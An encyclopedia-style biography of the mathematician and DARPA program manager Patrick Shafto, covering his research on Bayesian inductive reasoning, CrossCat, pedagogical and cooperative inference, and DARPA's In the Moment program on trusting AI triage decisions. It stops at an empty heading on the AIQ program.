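# Patrick Shafto: his career from cognitive science to mathematics and DARPA

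## Career from experimental psychology to mathematics and DARPA

Patrick Shafto is a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers University–Newark, in New Jersey. Since September 2023 he has also been a program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US military. He studies how people and machines learn. He came to mathematics late, after earning his degrees in physical therapy and experimental psychology.

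Shafto's May 2015 CV, *Patrick Shafto, PhD*, gives the date of each career step up to his move to Rutgers. The later dates come from his official DARPA biography, *Patrick Shafto*.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1998, 1999 | B.S. and M.S. in physical therapy, Northeastern University, Boston |
| 2002, 2004 | M.S. and Ph.D. in experimental psychology, Northeastern University |
| 2004–2007 | Postdoctoral associate, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
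| 2007–2015 | Assistant professor of psychology, University of Louisville; associate professor from 2013 |
| 2015– | Associate professor, later professor, of mathematics and computer science, Rutgers–Newark |
| 2019 | Co-founded Redpoll, an AI startup |
| 2021–2023 | Member of the School of Mathematics, Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton |
| September 2023– | Program manager, DARPA |

A short film in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Paths to Math*, a video series on how scholars came to mathematics, presents physical therapy as Shafto's "unexpected start" and follows him to his present research on where human and machine learning meet. In between, he earned a doctorate in experimental psychology, according to his CV; DARPA lists the degree without a subject. He could also fairly be called a cognitive psychologist, since he studied how people sort things into categories and reason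 from them.

Shafto changed departments gradually. At Louisville, he became affiliated faculty in the bioinformatics program in 2011, received a courtesy appointment in computer engineering and computer science in 2012, and taught psychology students to program. At Rutgers in 2015, his home department became mathematics and computer science, with a courtesy appointment in psychology. By then he had spent about ten years turning a question about how people think into statistical models, and then into software.

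### What fishermen know about sick fish

People draw confident conclusions from very little evidence. A child who has seen a few dogs can recognize the next one. In *Theory-based Bayesian models of inductive reasoning*, Tenenbaum, Kemp and Shafto called this the practical problem of induction. They thought it harder than the logical problem that has occupied philosophers since Hume, because children solve it from what look like far too few examples.

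Shafto first worked on the problem as a graduate student, with the Northeastern psychologist John Coley. In 2003 they published a comparison of how experts (commercial fishermen) and novices (undergraduates) reason about sea creatures. In experiments of this type, participants learn that one species has an unfamiliar property, then judge how likely another species is to have it. They can't answer from memory, so they have to rely on what they know about the animals and that sort of property. Shafto and Coley asked about both diseases and other properties to see whether people would reason differently about the two.

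Shafto, Kemp and colleagues later summarized the results in *Inductive reasoning about causally transmitted properties* (2008). The fishermen expected a disease to spread along the food web, from one species to the species that eat it, but did not reason this way about other properties. If herring had a disease, they thought a predator of herring was likely to have it too, but they treated a sick predator as weaker evidence about its prey. The undergraduates did not change their reasoning for diseases. The 2003 paper's subtitle describes the change from novice to expert as one from "naïve similarity to ecological knowledge."

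The undergraduates may have reasoned differently from the fishermen because they did not understand that eating spreads disease, or because they did not know which fish eats which. Shafto and colleagues suspected the second explanation, and their 2008 paper supports it. When they gave undergraduates species with familiar feeding relations, the undergraduates also used the food web to reason about diseases. This suggests that the fishermen knew more facts, not that they had a different way of thinking.

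The best-known theory of the time did not easily explain this asymmetry. The psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues had proposed in 1990 that people extend a property from one species to another according to how similar the two are. But people rate herring and tuna as about equally similar whichever one they start from, so similarity alone cannot explain why one inference is stronger than its reverse. Shafto and colleagues acknowledged that Osherson's group had not designed their model for such cases.

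### Bayesian inference

In 2004 Shafto went to MIT to work with Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who builds statistical models of human thought, and with Charles Kemp, who later moved to Carnegie Mellon University. Coley and Elizabeth Bonawitz, an MIT psychologist, joined them on the 2008 paper. The group used Bayesian inference to build a model that would reproduce the fishermen's reasoning.

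Bayesian inference is a rule for revising beliefs in light of data. It starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each, called the prior. When data arrive, one multiplies each prior by the probability of those data if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This shifts probability from hypotheses that predicted the data badly to those that predicted them well.

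Tuna eat herring, and a new disease might affect neither species, only the herring, only the tuna, or both. The model of Shafto and colleagues computes the prior probability of each of these four hypotheses from a background rate, which is the chance that a species catches the disease from outside the food web, and a transmission rate, which is the chance that the disease passes from prey to predator. As an illustration, let the background rate be 10% and the transmission rate 60%. If the herring are sick, the tuna stay healthy only by avoiding both routes, with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The prior for "herring only" is therefore 0.1 × 0.36, or 3.6%. The other priors in the first column are calculated in the same way.

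| Which species has the disease | Prior | After learning that herring have it | After learning that tuna have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Herring only | 3.6% | 36% | 0% |
| Tuna only | 9% | 0% | 58% |
| Both | 6.4% | 64% | 42% |

A hypothesis gives the news a probability of 1 if it includes the species known to be sick, and 0 if it doesn't. News that the herring are sick therefore eliminates "neither" and "tuna only." The remaining two hypotheses, at 3.6% and 6.4%, add up to 10%, and rescaling turns them into 36% and 64%. So if the herring are sick, the tuna are 64% likely to be sick too, but if the tuna are sick, the herring are only 42% likely to be. This is the fishermen's pattern, and the table shows why: a disease in the herring has a direct route into the tuna, while a disease in the tuna may have come from elsewhere.

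In general form, the probability that species *y* has a property, given that the species in the set *D* have it, is

p(*y* | *D*) = (total prior of the hypotheses that include both *D* and *y*) ÷ (total prior of the hypotheses that include *D*).

The formula isn't specific to food webs. All knowledge about the world is in the priors, which can be generated from either a food web or a family tree of species. Shafto and colleagues tested this directly by asking people to make judgments about diseases and genes in the same animals, then comparing those judgments with a model based on each structure. The food-web model predicted only the judgments about diseases, and the family-tree model only those about genes. In a further experiment with a more complicated, invented food web, the food-web model's predictions also closely matched people's judgments.

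The crossed result is good evidence that people hold at least two bodies of knowledge about the same animals and pick the one that suits the question. It doesn't show how they acquired either one. The researchers had supplied the food web and the family tree, and had decided which to use for each property.

### CrossCat

In *Learning Cross-cutting Systems of Categories* (2006), Shafto, Kemp and colleagues introduced CrossCat (short for cross-categorization), a statistical model that sorts the same objects into several different groupings, each explaining a different set of their features. Vikash Mansinghka, a co-author then also at MIT, became Shafto's main partner in turning the model into software. Shafto, Kemp and colleagues published the full account in *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization* (2011).

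People sort things in more than one way. Shafto and colleagues cite experiments by Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy, who showed people single foods, such as a bagel, and asked which categories each belonged to. About half the answers were kinds of food, like "grain," and 42% were occasions, like "eaten for breakfast." Yet most models of how people learn categories allowed only one grouping. The psychologist John Anderson published an influential example in 1991. It looks for a small number of categories whose members resemble one another, without the number being set in advance. Given a table of animals and their features, a version of it finds mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, and invertebrates, but it cannot also group the same animals by whether they live on land, in the sea or in the air.

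A table small enough to check by hand shows the difficulty.

| | Produces milk | Has feathers | Lays eggs | Lives at sea | Eats fish | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Bat | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sparrow | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Grouping the animals by anatomy puts the dolphin with the bat and the penguin with the sparrow. This fits only the first three columns, since the bat flies and the dolphin does not. Grouping them by habitat puts the dolphin with the penguin and the bat with the sparrow, which fits only the last three. The only single grouping that fits all six columns puts each animal in its own category, and then nothing learned about one animal can be applied to another.

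CrossCat keeps both groupings and assigns each column to one of them. A simplified calculation shows how much the second grouping helps. If every possible frequency of a feature within a category is equally likely at the outset, two animals in the same category both have the feature with probability 1/3 and both lack it with probability 1/3. The probability that a particular one has it and the other does not is 1/6. Under the anatomical grouping, the feathers column gets a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, because the two birds match and so do the two mammals. The flying column gets 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, because neither pair matches. Moving the three habitat columns to their own grouping raises each from 1/36 to 1/9, which makes the whole table 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as probable. This gain has to outweigh the model's built-in preference for few categories. In a table with more animals and more features,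 the gain from real structure of this kind soon does.

The problem is hard because it is circular. A learner has to know which features to look at to find the habitat grouping, but already having the grouping helps the learner see which features belong together. CrossCat infers the feature groups and the categories jointly. A computer starts from some arrangement, tries small changes such as moving one animal or splitting a category, and tends to keep the changes that raise the probability. Shafto and colleagues claim that the solution people reach reflects features and categories constraining each other. They do not suggest that people search for categories the way the computer does.

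Psychologists had offered two simpler explanations. One was that a person attends to some features and groups the objects by them. The other was that a person groups the objects first, notices which features the grouping fails to explain, and groups again to account for those. Shafto and colleagues wrote a model of each and compared both with CrossCat in two sets of simulations and experiments on how people sort objects. CrossCat fitted people's behavior best. Because they built the competing models themselves, the result counts against those versions of the two explanations, and someone could still devise a better one. They also acknowledged that CrossCat simplifies by assigning each feature to exactly one grouping, although "has blubber" seems to depend on both being a mammal and living in water.

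### From CrossCat to BayesDB and Redpoll

CrossCat's input is a table of objects and features, and the objects don't have to be animals. Much of the world's data comes in this form. In 2009 Mansinghka, Shafto and others presented CrossCat at a workshop of the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) as a method for finding overlapping clusters, with no mention of psychology in the title. By May 2015 the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* had accepted a long paper on it, pending revision.

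Shafto lists two programs from 2013 by the same five developers, including himself and Mansinghka. One is the CrossCat software, and the other is BayesDB, a database system with its own query language, BQL, for probabilistic data analysis and prediction. Another of the five, Baxter Eaves, wrote his undergraduate thesis, his master's and his 2014 doctorate under Shafto at Louisville, then went to MIT as a research engineer.

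DARPA paid for part of this work. From 2012 to 2015 Shafto was a co-principal investigator on a grant under XDATA, the agency's program on tools for analyzing very large data sets. The project was titled "Automated Bayesian CrossCat (ABC) Family of Machine Learning Systems," and his share was $219,646. He was thus a "performer," DARPA's term for a member of a team it pays to do a program's research, a decade before he began to run programs himself.

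Shafto co-founded Redpoll in 2019, but accounts of his role there differ. DARPA describes it as a startup focused on human-centered AI and lists him as its chief scientist from 2019 to 2023, the year he joined the agency. On his undated home page, *Patrick Shafto*, he gives his role as "Founder and Scientist-at-large" from 2019 to the present, and describes the company's business as machine learning and AI for "safety-intensive applications." The page also lists his DARPA programs, so the entry is not simply left over from before 2023. He probably gave up the chief scientist's job when he entered government but kept a looser connection, which would make both accounts right. DARPA does not mention the scientist-at-large title and Shafto does not define it, so it is unclear how much he still does for the company. Neither source connects Redpoll's products with CrossCat.

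### Awards and research at Rutgers

In 2012 the National Science Foundation gave Shafto a CAREER award, its grant for early-career faculty, worth $625,835 over five years, to study how instruction affects students' learning. It was his largest individual award by 2015 and was for his other line of research, on how people teach and learn from one another. Louisville honored his research in 2012–2013, and he spent the winter of 2015 as a fellow at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information. Rutgers appointed him to the Henry Rutgers Term Chair in Data Science for 2015–2020.

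Shafto's work at Rutgers has covered a wide range of subjects. Rutgers University lists grants for two computing clusters and a grant with Naomi Feldman on how to choose the best speech input for children who need help with language. He continued his research after going to DARPA. He is a co-investigator with Bonawitz on a project about guided instruction in the first years of school, which runs from August 2023 to July 2028. A 2024 paper of his is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and a November 2025 paper, with Eaves among the co-authors, is about smart homes that detect unusual events. DARPA credits him with more than 100 papers.

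### Program manager at DARPA

DARPA does little research in its own laboratories. It pays universities and companies to do it through programs with fixed goals, each with a manager. DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* states that managers "conceive, plan, and oversee" the research. A manager designs the program and sets out its goals and measures in a solicitation, the document that invites proposals. The manager then helps choose who will do the research, follows their work, and tries to get the results into use, which the agency calls transition.

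DARPA program managers serve for a few years at a time, often on leave from a university, and some return. DARPA's profile *Howard Shrobe* describes a computer scientist from MIT who had served "two tours" before he returned in April 2022. Shafto was in his fourth year at DARPA in December 2026. His home page lists three programs. In the Moment (ITM) and Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) both concern when people can trust an AI system, and Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) concerns AI for pure mathematics.

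Shafto joined DARPA's Information Innovation Office. On May 20, 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that the office was "once again" the Information Processing Techniques Office, a name from the agency's early years in computing. His official biography still uses the old name, so it is weak evidence of his position at the end of 2026. The most recent dated evidence that he held the post is ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*, the program of a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, which announced him as a DARPA program manager and a keynote speaker for July 10, 2026.

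## Research on teaching and learning from examples

People learn a great deal from examples that a parent or teacher picked out for them, but the food-web model and CrossCat both treat data as if no one had chosen it. In his other line of research, Shafto studies how much more a learner can infer from an example by knowing that someone chose it to be helpful. He and Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist, published a first version of their theory in 2008. They developed it fully with Thomas Griffiths, then at the University of California, Berkeley, in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (2014). They called it pedagogical sampling when a teacher picks examples to lead the learner to the right hypothesis, rather than at random.

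### How teacher and learner reason about each other

The model has two equations, one for each person. Here *h* is a hypothesis, *d* is the data shown, and ∝ means "is proportional to."

P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^α

The first equation is ordinary Bayesian inference, except that the learner considers how likely a helpful teacher would be to show *d* if *h* were true. In the second, the teacher favors data that will leave the learner confident in the right hypothesis, and the power α sets the strength of that preference. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and as α grows, the teacher comes to pick only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues fixed α at 1 throughout, so a teacher is twice as likely to show an example that leaves the learner twice as confident.

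Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who assumes the examples are chosen at random, work out how a teacher would respond to that learner, then how a learner would respond to that teacher, and so on until the answers stop changing.

Suppose rule A allows only item *a*, rule B allows *a* and *b*, and a learner initially considers the rules equally likely. If the example is chosen at random, it will always be *a* under rule A and will be *a* half the time under rule B. A learner who sees *a* and assumes random choice therefore gives rule A a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

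A teacher who wants to convey rule B can anticipate this. The learner would give B a probability of only 1/3 after seeing *a*, but would be certain of it after seeing *b*. The teacher chooses between the examples in proportion to these probabilities, 1/3 to 1, and so shows *a* one time in four. A learner who knows that gives rule A a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 4/5 after seeing *a*.

| Round | Chance that a teacher of rule B shows *a* | Learner's belief in rule A after seeing *a* |
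|---|---|---|
| 1 (random examples) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 10 | 1/20 | 20/21 |
| *n* | 1/(2*n*) | 2*n*/(2*n* + 1) |

The belief approaches 1. In the limit, *a* stands for rule A and *b* stands for rule B, although *a* fits both rules and the two people never agreed on a code.

The equations can have more than one solution, and the starting point determines which one the rounds reach. Shafto and colleagues always started from random examples. They also left open how people arrive at a solution, since someone could behave as it predicts without any rounds of "she thinks that I think."

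### The rectangle game

To test the model, Shafto and colleagues had 73 undergraduates at the University of Louisville play a computer game. Eighteen of them began as teachers. They saw 30 rectangles, one at a time, on a board and clicked on two points inside or outside each one to help a learner guess where it was. According to the model, points inside the rectangle should go in opposite corners, and points outside should go just beyond the edge. People did almost exactly this. After a correction for area, corners accounted for 87% of the inside points, and the band nearest the rectangle accounted for 97% of the outside points.

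The same 18 people and another 26 then played as learners, using points they believed a teacher had chosen. Given two inside points, they tended to draw a tight rectangle with the points in its corners. The remaining 29 picked their own points to ask about, and their rectangles did not show this pattern. When one point was inside and one outside, however, only the people who had already been teachers put the inside point in a corner. This result did not fit the model, so how well the model describes learners may depend partly on whether they have done some teaching.

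The comparison between learners also has a weakness, because people who chose their own points saw different evidence from the others. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers showed 84 people three lines of different lengths and asked which other lines belonged to the same category. They told some people that a teacher had picked the three lines and others that the lines were a random sample. In each group, this was true for some people and false for others. Those told that a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths, whether or not it was true. This experiment is the better evidence that people's beliefs about how examples were chosen change what they learn from them.

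### The toy experiment

If a helpful teacher shows everything that matters, a learner can also draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. For example, a toy that squeaks might also light up. An adult who knew about a light and wanted to explain the toy would show it, so a child who is shown only the squeak should conclude that there is no light and stop looking for one. If the adult found the squeak by accident, the squeak is no evidence of whether the toy lights up.

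Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested this on 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. Their toy, made of colored pipes, had four hidden functions: it squeaked, lit up, played notes, and contained a mirror that showed the child's face in reverse. In the "taught" condition, the experimenter said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak. In the "interrupted" condition, she did the same, then hurried off, saying she had forgotten something. In the "accidental" condition, she pretended to discover the squeak by chance. In the last condition, she only looked at the toy. The children then each played alone for as long as they liked.

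| Condition | Children | Play time | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 25 | 119 s | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 20 | 180 s | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental | 20 | 133 s | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 20 | 206 s | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

The taught children tried fewer things and found fewer functions than the other children. The most informative comparison is with the interrupted condition, because those children received the same friendly lesson and the only difference was that they had a reason to think it was unfinished. Play time is the weakest measure, because taught children played only 14 seconds less than those who saw the accident, and it did not differ reliably between conditions in the second experiment.

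That experiment, with 64 children, tested a less obvious prediction. In the model, a teacher picks examples to suit what a particular learner already believes. A lesson that a child overhears should therefore restrict exploration if the pupil is another child, who probably knows about as much as the listener, but not if the pupil is an adult. Children who were taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions. Those who overheard another child's lesson found 0.75, and those who overheard a lesson to their own parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues could not fully rule out that children paid less attention to a parent's lesson, but they pointed out that the children learned to make the toy squeak equally well in both cases.

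In their view, the drawbacks of instruction depend on how much the teacher knows and how likely children are to find things out for themselves. They did not conclude that adults should stop teaching. Their experimenter had deliberately held back three functions, and a teacher who showed all four would have left little to discover.

### Replications and an objection

The effect has also been found in younger children. In *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) found that, among 77 American two-year-olds, exploration was narrower after a lesson than after an interrupted lesson, an accident or no demonstration. A second experiment again found restricted exploration, this time among 66 American and Yucatec Mayan two-year-olds. Yucatec Mayan children learn mainly by watching others. Hyowon Gweon and Laura Schulz worked on both this study and the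 2011 one, so it is not a fully independent check.

Rebeka Zsoldos and Ildikó Király, psychologists in Budapest, ran a more independent replication and found the main effect again, though less clearly than in the original study. For *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025), they gave a new toy with four functions to 148 Hungarian preschoolers, the same ages as those in the 2011 study. Children who had watched an adult's lesson tried an average of 4.4 kinds of action, compared with about 6 in the other groups. They also found fewer of the toy's other functions than children who had seen no demonstration. But the corresponding comparison with the other three experimental groups just missed the researchers' stricter threshold for significance, and play time hardly varied.

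The objection comes from a condition added in 2025. The adult let the child find a function alone, then briefly took the toy away and said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children spent as much of their play time on that function as the taught children did, but they tried 5.8 kinds of action, not reliably fewer than children who had received no lesson. Zsoldos and Király concluded that teaching and exploration can complement each other, and that the demonstration is what holds children back. They also cited earlier research in which teachers passed on knowledge by asking open-ended questions, without reducing exploration.

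This objection counts more against the broad claim that teaching limits exploration than against the model's equations. The model predicts restricted exploration when a knowledgeable person has selected the evidence, and here the child had found it. Bonawitz and colleagues had already argued that eye contact and a teacherly tone are neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect. The objection still poses some problem for the equations, because an adult who stops a child after one discovery and announces that this is how the toy works has also chosen what to point out, and the 2011 model doesn't account for that choice. The Hungarian data are also somewhat mixed. With demonstration and discovery pooled, children tried fewer kinds of action after teacherly comments (5.1) than after neutral ones (6.1).

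### Cooperative inference

At Rutgers, Shafto and his new colleagues gave the theory a general mathematical form that no longer depended on rectangles or toys. In this general theory, which they called cooperative inference, teacher and learner each reason about how the other reasons. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) expressed it as an operation on a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each set of data that a teacher could show.

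With equal priors and a power of 1, the learner's equation rescales each row of the table to sum to 1, and the teacher's equation does the same to each column. Solving the two together means rescaling the rows and columns in turn until the table stops changing. Mathematicians already knew this procedure as the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, after Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp, who proved in 1967 when it converges.

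Yang and colleagues worked through the same case of rules A and B, but began with a table that recorded only which items each rule allows. Their learner therefore starts at 1/2 instead of 2/3, then moves to 3/4 and 5/6, still approaching 1. They also defined a "cooperative index," the average probability that the learner infers the hypothesis the teacher had in mind. It is 1 when teaching always succeeds.

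Their main theorem gives the conditions for that. It assumes:

- a finite number of hypotheses and the same number of possible data sets;
- equal priors over both;
- a starting table that teacher and learner share;
- at least one way to pair every hypothesis with a different data set that it allows.

Under these assumptions, the cooperative index is 1 if and only if there is exactly one such pairing. Rules A and B meet this condition because rule A can pair only with *a*, which leaves *b* for rule B.

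Teaching can no longer be perfect if rule A produces *b* one time in ten while rule B still produces each item half the time, because a second pairing becomes possible, with *b* for A and *a* for B. A result in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) makes the limit easy to calculate. Rescaling rows and columns never changes the table's cross ratio, which is the product of the two entries on one diagonal divided by the product of the two on the other. Here the ratio is (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 9. The only table with that ratio whose rows and columns all add up to 1 has 3/4 on one diagonal and 1/4 on the other. However long the two people reason about each other, a learner who sees *a* ends up 75% sure of rule A, and the cooperative index is 0.625.

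This matters because many statistical models, including those that use a bell curve for random error, give every possible observation at least a tiny probability under every hypothesis. Yang and colleagues compared error curves in a simple problem, choosing between a straight line and a parabola. When errors were limited in size, some choice of data always allowed perfect teaching, but this was not true with the bell curve. They suggested that engineers could use such constraints to build AI models that people can understand from a few examples. The theorem is less useful when teacher and learner start from different tables, as a teacher and a confused student often do.

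### The link to optimal transport

The alternating procedure also solves a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving things at the lowest cost. One example is finding the cheapest way to ship ore from several mines to several factories, given each mine's output, each factory's needs and the cost of each route. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019), Shafto's group treated hypotheses and data as the two ends of such a problem. Priors take the place of the outputs and needs, and the costs depend on how well each data item fits each hypothesis. The group used a version that also favors spreading shipments over several routes, and proved that its best plans are exactly the tables that row-and-column rescaling produces.

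One benefit is speed. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* cites Marco Cuturi's 2013 finding that rescaling is several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary methods for transport problems. Another is that the priors no longer have to be equal, since one can rescale the rows and columns to any suitable totals. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extended the theory from a single batch of examples to a lesson with several rounds, in which teacher and learner update their shared table each round.

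### Explaining an AI by teaching it

An AI model that classifies images can learn from more than a million pictures, too many for anyone to look through to see why it made a particular decision. Bayesian teaching applies Shafto's theory to this problem by showing people the few examples that would best teach them what the model does.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied Bayesian teaching to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Suppose the classifier calls a picture of a barn a flagpole. The researchers take many random sets of four training pictures, two of barns and two of flagpoles, and calculate how likely a simulated learner who had seen only those four would be to make the same mistake. The sets with a high probability are the helpful ones. For the simulated learner, they used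 a modified version of the same classifier, reasoning that it labels images much as people do.

They also applied the method to single pixels to produce a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the decision. The calculation matched an existing technique called RISE, so Bayesian teaching offered a new justification for that technique.

In the experiment, 631 people recruited online each saw 150 pictures and guessed which of two labels "the robot" would give. The researchers had picked the pictures so that the classifier was right on 50 and wrong on 100. Someone who knew every correct answer and assumed that the robot did too would correctly guess its label on only a third of the trials. The researchers called this mistaken assumption belief projection.

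| How often people predicted the AI's label | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and saliency maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Pictures the AI got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Pictures the AI got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people did project their beliefs onto the AI, especially for familiar categories. Explanations made them better at spotting the AI's mistakes and slightly worse at recognizing its successes. The overall gain of about five points therefore depends on the unusual mix of pictures. On these figures, explanations would improve people's overall accuracy only if the classifier were wrong on more than about 36% of pictures. If the classifier were right 90% of the time, they would lower it from about 80% to 75%. Explanations could still be useful where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

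Across all the conditions, adding the four teaching examples made no significant difference, so they contributed less than the headline result suggests. Helpful examples worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, especially for unfamiliar categories such as similar breeds of terrier, but not when it was wrong. People recognized the classifier's errors mainly from the saliency maps. Yang and colleagues saw the examples and maps as complementary, and concluded from the better results with helpful examples that explanations need to be selected carefully.

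DARPA paid for part of this research. The 2017 theorem paper and the 2021 paper on the experiment both acknowledge the same agreement with DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Neither names a program, but in his slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek of DARPA presents Bayesian teaching as the work of a Rutgers team in the agency's Explainable AI program, which funded ways to make AI decisions understandable to their users. With GE Healthcare, the Rutgers team used examples to explain how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung in medical images. According to Turek, radiologists in a user study predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the condition itself. If so, they had learned to distinguish the algorithm's likely answer from the patient's actual condition, though the slides give no figures for the study.

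## Two DARPA programs on when to trust AI

Shafto's two programs on trust in AI deal with different kinds of decisions. In the Moment (ITM) examines whether people would let an algorithm make choices on which experts disagree, such as which casualty to treat first. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) covers tasks with checkable answers and funds mathematics that could predict how often an AI system will get them right. Shafto took over ITM from Matt Turek and has run AIQ since DARPA launched it in 2024.

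### Deciding as a particular expert would

DARPA announced ITM in March 2022 with Turek as its manager, and Shafto was managing it by October 2024. Most AI tests compare a system's answers with an answer key. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Turek explained that this doesn't work for decisions where trusted people disagree and no answer is clearly right. Traffic rules give developers of self-driving cars a fixed standard, but two experienced officers in the same battle may choose different tactics.

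Turek found a substitute in medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers collect outlines from several of them and check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the spread. ITM's researchers collect decisions instead of outlines, and they call an algorithm aligned if it decides as a particular trusted expert would. This is narrower than the usual meaning of AI alignment, which is getting a system to pursue the goals people intend for it. Two algorithms can both be aligned in ITM's sense and still make different decisions if the experts they match disagree.

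Researchers begin by measuring the expert. They present triage scenarios in which each possible answer reflects a high or low level of some attribute. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* describes a set of such scenarios, and *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) drew its attributes from earlier research and from interviews with triage experts. ITM's evaluation team, led by Jennifer McVay of the defense contractor CACI, used four attributes:

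- merit focus, or how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation;
- affiliation focus, or how far a medic favors patients from their own military unit;
- personal safety, or how much weight a medic gives to their own safety when in danger;
- search or stay, or how readily a medic leaves current patients to look for others.

As a simplified example, suppose a medic puts the less blameworthy patient first in eight out of ten scenarios. Developers set a language model to that level of merit focus, for example by describing it in the model's instructions, and give the model new scenarios. The model matches this medic well if it puts the less blameworthy patient first in seven out of ten, and badly if it does so in only three, though it might then suit another medic.

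*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports that algorithms adjusted in this way matched their targets significantly better than an unadjusted baseline. This was true for all four attributes and for combinations of the four taken from real participants. The result held for different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

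### Do medics trust an algorithm that decides as they do?

A good match is useful to DARPA only if it leads people to trust the algorithm. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the algorithm. McVay and colleagues tested whether a good match leads to such trust among members of the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. They recruited 75 people, including 52 combat medics, and analyzed results from 64.

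The researchers measured each person's attributes, then showed them decisions by algorithms that matched them closely, matched them poorly, or had no alignment target. Participants rated how much they trusted each one. Closer alignment predicted higher trust, with a correlation of .22 for single attributes and .23 for several together. These correlations imply that alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

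The participants also had to choose which algorithm they would delegate to, and they preferred the aligned algorithm to the baseline in 85% of these choices. This is compatible with the 5% figure because the two measure different things. Ratings also vary because some people are more trusting than others or use the scale differently. A direct choice between two algorithms removes much of that variation, so it can reveal a consistent preference even when the margin is small.

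The medics had to choose between two algorithms and could not reject both, so the 85% does not show that they would hand over triage. Turek's 2022 plan included a human triage professional as a control, with participants unaware of which decisions came from the human. The slides report no result for such a comparison, which would be better evidence of whether people are willing to delegate to a machine.

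### Objections to delegating triage

An algorithm that copies an expert faithfully will also copy the expert's prejudices. *ALIGN* (2025) includes a scenario in which a thief is hurt more seriously than a person who tried to stop the theft. An unadjusted language model treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. With a high setting for "moral desert," an attribute close to merit focus, the model treats the other person first.

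In ITM's terms, the adjusted model is well aligned with anyone who holds that view. But the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, so it rules out ranking them by blame or by unit. A commander could set merit focus to zero, since measuring an attribute does not require setting it high. But the algorithm would then no longer decide as the chosen expert does, and that likeness was supposed to be the reason for trusting it.

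Shared values are also not enough if the algorithm misjudges the facts. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that a rational person can delegate every possible decision to an agent only if she totally trusts its beliefs, even when its values match hers. If their values differ, they must still match almost perfectly. A medic who delegates only one kind of decision can accept a weaker standard, but an algorithm with exactly the medic's priorities is still dangerous if it overlooks internal bleeding. McVay and colleagues describe their aim as AI "beyond competence," so ITM's alignment adds to medical skill rather than replacing it.

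DARPA has addressed the ethical concerns partly through the program's design. From the start, ITM included a separate area of work on legal, moral and ethical advice and on military policy. DARPA (2023) reported that Turek expected both fully automated uses and semi-automated ones in which people could override the algorithm. An override is less useful when people have little time to review decisions, as in a mass-casualty event, the setting for ITM's second phase. That shortage of time is also one reason to want an algorithm there.

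Shafto discussed these questions with ITM's researchers and ethics advisers in an October 2024 podcast. In its summary of the episode, *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), DARPA asks when a person would delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, and whether the AI should share the morals of trustworthy people. It answers that AI needs "fundamentally different approaches" before people can trust it "and not be foolish to do so." DARPA (2023) had attributed this phrase to the Information Innovation Office, then under Kathleen Fisher, six months before Shafto joined, so the wording is not his. The study of medics tested only the first part of DARPA's standard, whether people trust the algorithm. Whether they would be foolish to do so depends on what happens to patients.

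### The case for AIQ

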